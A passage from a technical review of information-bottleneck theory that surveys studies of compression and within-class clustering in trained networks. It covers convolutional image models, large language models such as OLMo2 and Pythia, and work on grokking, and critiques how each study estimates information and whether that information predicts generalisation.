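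In seven of the ImageNet networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Much of this loss comes from the architecture, because networks with random weights also lose information. Averaged over layers, R² was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The difference, trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In three of those 10 networks, the difference was less than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to separate from the effect of the decoder.

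Training also had opposing effects on recoverability. The researchers copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. Copying either how strongly the weights stretch different directions or how often each unit is active lowered R² in all 13 networks. Copying the directions raised it in 11. A network can therefore keep more of some features and less of others, with little change in the total.

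A low R² doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has lost information, because neighbouring patches overlap. If the layer has as many output channels as input channels, a 3 × 3 filter takes in nine times as many numbers as the layer produces at each position. But the layer as a whole can produce as many numbers as it receives, and information missing from the output at one position may be in the outputs at its neighbours.

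Unlike mutual information, R² also gives more weight to features with higher variance. Suppose a patch consists of two independent Gaussian features with variances of 100 and 1.

| | Variance recovered, large feature | Variance recovered, small feature | R² | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 99% | 0% | 0.98 | 3.3 bits |
| Layer B | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 5.0 bits |

Layer B holds more information, but layer A has the higher R². Spiridonov and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a ResNet18. They modelled the inputs to four of its layers as Gaussian, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. In the three layers after the first, trained filters held less information than random ones at every noise level. In one of these layers, at the lowest noise level, the trained filters held 206 bits and the random ones 261. Yet in two of the three layers, the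 trained filters had the higher R² when noise was low.

This is some evidence that training makes individual layers discard information, although it comes from a Gaussian model of a few layers. The study compares trained networks with networks that have random weights, so it cannot show whether the information is lost in a separate phase of training. It also does not relate recoverability to test error.

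### Where the studies agree

| Study | Networks and data | How the researchers obtained the information | Did hidden layers compress? | Relation to accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabrié and colleagues | Wide networks, artificial data | Formula with assumed noise | Yes with ReLU and hardtanh, no in a linear network | No clear link |
| *Adaptive Estimators* | Small networks, 2017 task | Bins and noise matched to each layer | Depended on activation function and starting weights | No significant link in hidden layers |
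| Lorenzen and colleagues | Networks with 256 levels, 2017 task and MNIST | Exact count over the dataset | 2017 task: last hidden layer with tanh, none with ReLU; MNIST: slightly in a narrow network | Not tested; wider MNIST networks were more accurate |
| Adilova and colleagues | Dropout networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Dropout noise | In most networks | Not tested directly |
| Butakov and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | Dropout noise and four-number summaries | Several small falls | Not tested |
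| Raj and colleagues | Binary networks, 2017 task and MNIST | Count of binary patterns | No separate phase on the 2017 task; from the start on MNIST | No direct comparison |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | 375 binary networks, four datasets | Count of binary patterns, mostly in narrow layers | In most cases | Positive, negative or absent |
| Spiridonov and colleagues | 13 convolutional networks, ImageNet and CIFAR | Reconstruction, not mutual information | Trained layers less recoverable than random ones in 10 of 13 networks | Not tested |

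Compression occurs during training in some networks, including some with ReLU units, but not in all. Whether it occurs depends on the architecture, activation function, starting weights and regularisation. None of the studies that compared compression with accuracy found that networks with more compressed hidden layers consistently performed better on new data.

None of the eight studies measured a learning curve either, so they do not test whether I(X;T) grows with training-set size n at the rate the input compression bound would need to match a measured exponent. Narrow binary layers would suit such a test because researchers can estimate their information reliably at every n.

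## Compression in language models and revised definitions of it

Several researchers have kept the idea that networks learn by compressing their inputs but have redefined compression. Some estimate it from the directions of a language model's activations, some from the way input features combine to determine the output, and some from how tightly a network clusters each class. To support the original theory, a new measure would have to be finite, measurable in practice and able to predict error on new data. To explain power-law learning curves, it would also have to determine how error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows.

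### Estimating information in a language model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a large language model is a form of lossy compression. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

At the simplest level of their analysis, X is the current token and Y is the next one. They also used sequences of two, three and four tokens on each side. The estimate of I(X;T) uses 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens:

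1. Take the activations for each token in one layer and scale them to length one, so that only their direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points. Divide each token among them in shares that add up to one, with larger shares for directions closer to its own.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same for each value of X separately, using only the tokens with that value, and average these entropies according to how common each value is.
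5. Subtract the second entropy from the first, divide by log 100, and average over the layers.

Replacing X with Y in the same procedure gives I(T;Y). The results lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying all the activations by a constant does not change them. In effect, the method replaces each token's activations with one reference point drawn at random, using the shares as probabilities, so it measures at most 6.6 bits per layer. The exact information is far larger, since transformers almost surely give different prompts different representations. Conklin and colleagues therefore present their estimates as useful for comparing models on the same text, not as the true entropy of the representations.

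### Compression in the larger models

In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose early in training. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining training, while I(T;Y) stayed roughly constant at the single-token level. The fall began at about the time the loss started to level off. The pattern held with 50 reference points and with text from two other datasets. With sequences of three or four tokens, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both fell. The researchers suggest that this is because the text before and after a given point has nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

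The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smallest model completed the first phase, but then its information oscillated and it did not compress much. Conklin and colleagues concluded that a model may need to be a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

Two other families complicate this conclusion. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, did compress, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on about 43, was still expanding late in training. The smallest OLMo2 model, with about 4,000 tokens per parameter, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, with about 6,500, both failed to reach the compression of the larger OLMo2 models. The researchers think the larger Pythia model needed more training and the small OLMo2 model had too much data to compress. If so, more data first makes compression possible and later prevents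 it, whereas scaling laws describe a loss that keeps falling as data increases.

### Distance from an assumed line

Conklin and colleagues also state that models approach the optimal bottleneck curve, but they could compute that curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. The calculation stopped converging for larger ones, so they assumed that the curve is the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) until it levels off at I(X;Y). In the largest case they could compute, the curve levelled off at 0.7 on their scale, and no model's single-token I(X;T) ended above 0.15. They measured closeness to the line by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality.

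The curve has this shape when X determines Y, but the current token does not determine the next one. In the earlier example with labels that are wrong one time in ten, the best possible representations have ratios between 0.53 and 0.64. All of them are optimal, but the more compressed ones have higher ratios. A model with a ratio below 1 may therefore hold no irrelevant information, and its ratio can rise without the model getting closer to the true curve. The paper notes in a footnote that the line is generally looser than the true curve.

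The data processing inequality guarantees that the line is an upper limit only if T depends on nothing except X. In that case, a model close to the line would also be close to the true curve, which lies between them. But a language model's activations also depend on earlier tokens, so they can lie above the line. For example, in a text that alternates between two randomly chosen words, activations that stored only the previous word would determine the next word but carry no information about the current one, which would put them far above the line.

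The ratio was closer to 1 for longer sequences, which Conklin and colleagues interpret as better compression of context, but the rarity of these sequences could also raise the ratio towards 1. If every sequence occurred only once in the sample, each value of X and each value of Y would select a single token's activations, so the two estimates would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained model. Four-token sequences are rare enough for this to matter, and Conklin and colleagues describe the estimates for them as noisy. They found the estimates for up to three tokens more stable.

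I(X;T) falls during training regardless of the assumed line. The claim that models approach optimal compression depends on that line, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Benchmark scores and training loss

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families. They calculated rank correlations between single-token estimates and average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

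| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

These results support the compression account more than those for small networks did, because the information was measured on ordinary web text and the scores came from unrelated tests. However, the models differ in their training data and methods, which could affect both. The researchers adjusted the correlations for the number of parameters, but not for these differences. The ratio also did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07).

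The strongest predictor of performance was how much information the activations contained about whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response. Better models keep more of this information, so the result does not support the idea that discarding information improves performance. Post-training increased this information in the Llama models and the latest Gemma models, but not consistently in earlier Gemma models.

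The study does not fit an exponent or predict how loss depends on n. Its training curves are still relevant because later checkpoints have seen more data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the steepest fall in loss came before the ratio began to rise, so compression could at most explain the slower improvement afterwards.

The estimates cannot support the input compression bound either. Even at the maximum of 6.6 bits, the two-label bound for 4 trillion independent examples would limit the generalisation gap to less than 0.0004 percentage points, so further compression could hardly reduce the gap. That limit would apply only to a model that predicted from the reference point alone.

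### Other measures in language models

Different measures of compression show different patterns over training for the same models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how widely activations spread across directions in OLMo2 and Pythia. After a short initial phase, the activations spread across more directions, then later concentrated along fewer. This happened even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Further training may bring more rounds of expansion and compression.

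*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that representations were most compressed, as measured by entropy, in the middle layers, but separated texts clearly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, tend to inhibit compression in transformers.

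Some compression may also have little to do with learning a task. In networks trained to predict the next step of a sequence, *Invariance before structure* (2026) found an early phase of compression that occurred with or without the task. Only the compression that came later required the network to learn the structure of the sequences.

*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* gives more direct evidence that compression can help, because it intervenes in training with an algorithm that alternates between memorisation and compression. In GPT-2, the algorithm halved an entropy-based measure of the representations and improved cross-entropy loss by 4.8%. However, the algorithm may also help in ways unrelated to compression, and a lower loss at one data size does not imply a different power-law exponent.

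### Synergy and a new complexity term

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) changes the definition of compression more radically. It replaces I(X;T) with a measure of how much individual input features reveal about the output. The measure is based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination.

The standard example is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are independent and fair, neither one alone says anything about the output, but together they determine it. For N features, Westphal and colleagues define

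synergy = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. They argue that networks generalise better when they combine features synergistically. Their complexity term, which takes the place of I(X;T), is therefore

(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

Q describes pairs of predictions and labels, with extra weight on pairs that occur more often than they would by chance. Suppose two labels are equally common and a network is right nine times in ten. Each correct pair occurs 1.8 times as often as it would by chance, and each incorrect pair 0.2 times as often, so Q mostly reflects correct predictions. If every prediction is correct, Q equals Y, which gives the values in this table.

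| Label for two fair bits | I(X;Y) | Information from each bit alone | Synergy | New complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 bit | 0 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.81 bits | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Copy of the first bit | 1 bit | 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

The new term does not involve any hidden layer. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the term's value on those examples depends only on the data. A network that memorised the examples would then have the same value as one that learned the underlying rule, although their errors on new data could be very different.

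Westphal and colleagues prove that, with perfect training accuracy, the original bottleneck objective is never larger than their new one. They conclude that optimising the old objective also optimises the new one, but this does not follow, because raising a lower bound need not change the quantity it bounds. In the case their theorem covers, the new objective has the same value for every network that fits the data.

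The new term is finite for classification into a fixed set of labels, since it cannot exceed the entropy of Q. With continuous outputs, it can be infinite if a single feature determines the output exactly, or if all the features but one do so together. The researchers interpret an infinite value as a sign that the output does not depend on synergy.

### Where the new term shows compression

Westphal and colleagues repeated the activation-function experiments with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish. With binning, the original measure showed compression only for tanh, but their term fell during training for all five. They also tested networks that learned simple arithmetic functions, ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and BERT, a language model that they trained to classify news headlines. They then repeated these experiments with two other estimators, a kernel density estimator and one that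 transforms the variables and treats them as Gaussian.

| Experiment | Binning | Kernel estimator | Gaussian estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five activation functions | New term compresses for all, original only for tanh | New term compresses for all, original for none | Both often compress, but the new term often rises again |
| Simple functions | New term compresses for all five | New term compresses, sometimes rising again | New term falls while the network is still fitting |
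| ResNets | New term compresses at all four depths | No interpretable pattern | No interpretable pattern |
| BERT, after training on random labels | Both measures give clearer paths | Both compress gradually | No interpretable pattern |

The ReLU result holds with both binning and the kernel estimator. The ResNet result depends on binning, and the Gaussian estimator often shows compression with the original measure too.

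The binned ResNet values may also be unreliable. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers reduced each image's 3,072 numbers to 50 features, then used 5,000 images and 30 bins per feature. With one feature left out, the other 49 probably still give nearly every image its own combination of bins. The estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) would then equal the entropy of Q, whatever the true relation between the features and the output, and about half of the complexity term would measure only how varied the outputs are. With 25 features per image instead of 50, the paths became erratic.

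The main evidence about generalisation uses a different quantity. Westphal and colleagues trained ResNets of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped images. For each ResNet, they trained a second network to reproduce its predictions from the original images, and measured the share of the predictions' entropy that this second network could not account for. A larger share means the predictions depended more on the random cropping and flipping. ResNets with a larger share tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (correlation −0.79), but they also differed in depth, which could have influenced both.

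The researchers tested the complexity term against three strengths of adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to cause errors. The term stayed high under the strongest attack, which also prevented the network from learning well. Three conditions provide little evidence about whether the term predicts test error more generally. They neither varied n to measure a learning curve nor derived a relation between the term and n.

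### Delayed generalisation and variation within classes

Some networks fit their training data long before they perform well on new data, a delay known as grokking. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) attribute both grokking and late compression to shrinking variation within each class. Goldfeld and colleagues had already interpreted measured compression as clustering. Sakamoto and Sato add theorems that relate the clustering to test error, information and the timing of training.

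They divide the activations of the last hidden layer by the length of the longest activation vector that any possible input produces. The within-class variance, v, is then the average over all possible inputs of the squared distance between an input's activations and the mean for its class. It is never more than 1, and rescaling the whole layer doesn't change it. Developers can estimate it from examples without choosing bins or noise.

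Their first theorem limits the test error. With two classes, let m be the distance from a class's mean to the boundary between the classes, on the same scale. If the mean is on the correct side, the error for that class is at most

v / (v + m²).

For m = 0.3, this limit is 50% at v = 0.09, 10% at v = 0.01 and 1.1% at v = 0.001. With more classes, the limit is the sum of the limits for all the wrong classes. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a value falls far to one side of its average.

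The second theorem concerns information. To make I(X;T) finite, Sakamoto and Sato add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the rescaled activations. They prove that

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ v / (2σ²),

in natural units, with v averaged over the classes. The left side is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. For v = 0.01, the limit is 0.72 bits if σ is 0.1 and 72 bits if σ is 0.01. The information bound therefore still depends on an arbitrary noise level, but the error bound does not. In this account, a smaller v reduces the limits on both error and irrelevant information, so I(X;T) is not a step in the explanation of generalisation.

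### From training examples to an error bound

A developer can measure the variance only on a sample. The third theorem bounds the difference between v and the variance on the training examples. The bound grows with the size of the network's weights and, up to logarithmic factors, is proportional to 1/√n_c, where n_c is the number of training examples in a class. It holds for all encoders at once, so unlike the input compression bound, it covers encoders learned from the same examples.

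Sakamoto and Sato's theorems imply an upper limit on the learning curve, although they do not derive the curve itself. If the variance on the training examples falls to zero, v is at most of order 1/√n_c. Substituting this into the first theorem gives a limit on test error that also falls roughly as n^(−1/2), provided that m and the weight factor stay fixed. Unlike the input compression bound, this limit applies to the test error itself, but it has the same exponent of 1/2. It does not explain why measured exponents are smaller or vary between tasks.

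The limit is also far too loose for practical use. With the constants in the proof, it exceeds 100 for the main experiment, which used roughly 100 images per digit, although v cannot exceed 1. Even under the most favourable assumptions about the weights, the limit would fall below 1 only with about 20 million images per digit.

The last theorem explains the delay. When a network is trained with squared loss and weight decay of strength λ, the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on λ, but the upper bound on the time needed for the classes to contract is proportional to 1/λ. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training examples.

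### Experiments on the delay

In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images. They made the initial weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking. The within-class variance on the training images fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training images. Stronger weight decay made both happen sooner. After 100,000 steps, the network had 100% accuracy on the training images and 88% on the test images.

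The estimated irrelevant information fell too, but some estimates were negative, which the true value cannot be. The researchers used the four-number summaries of Butakov and colleagues and estimated several entropies separately, so the errors did not cancel. A second measure of statistical dependence followed the variance more closely. In a ResNet18 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, both estimates of irrelevant information also fell late in training.

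The variance did not always track accuracy. A convolutional network trained on MNIST did not show grokking, because its classes were already compact when it first fitted the training data. In a small transformer trained on the same images, test accuracy followed the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them, rather than the variance alone, which is consistent with the role of m in the error bound. Transformers trained on three text datasets did not show grokking either, although on two of them accuracy improved gradually as the variance fell.

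The researchers varied the training-set size n in two of their experiments but did not fit an exponent in either. On FashionMNIST, test accuracy rose slightly earlier with 3,000 training images than with 1,000, but two sizes are too few to test an exponent. In the other experiment, which trained a small transformer on MNIST, they saw no grokking.

### Networks that generalise without clustering

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found that clustering can come before generalisation. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic and measured the variance within classes relative to the distance between class means. This ratio began to fall while the networks were still memorising. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the ratio also falls when class means move apart, which happens as a network fits its training data, whereas their own measure isolates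 the variance within classes.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that clustering is necessary. Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on tight, well-separated clusters. The ratio rose steadily, but accuracy on new images was as good as in ordinary training. Since the penalty could also raise the ratio by bringing class means closer together, the experiment does not show exactly how much variance a network can have without losing accuracy. It also does not contradict the error bound, under which low variance is sufficient for low error if the class means are far enough from the boundary, but not necessary.

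Han and colleagues instead favour flatness as the explanation for good generalisation. In a flat solution, small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. When they pushed networks away from flat solutions throughout training, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, complete clustering leads to flatness, which could explain why clustering and good generalisation often occur together.
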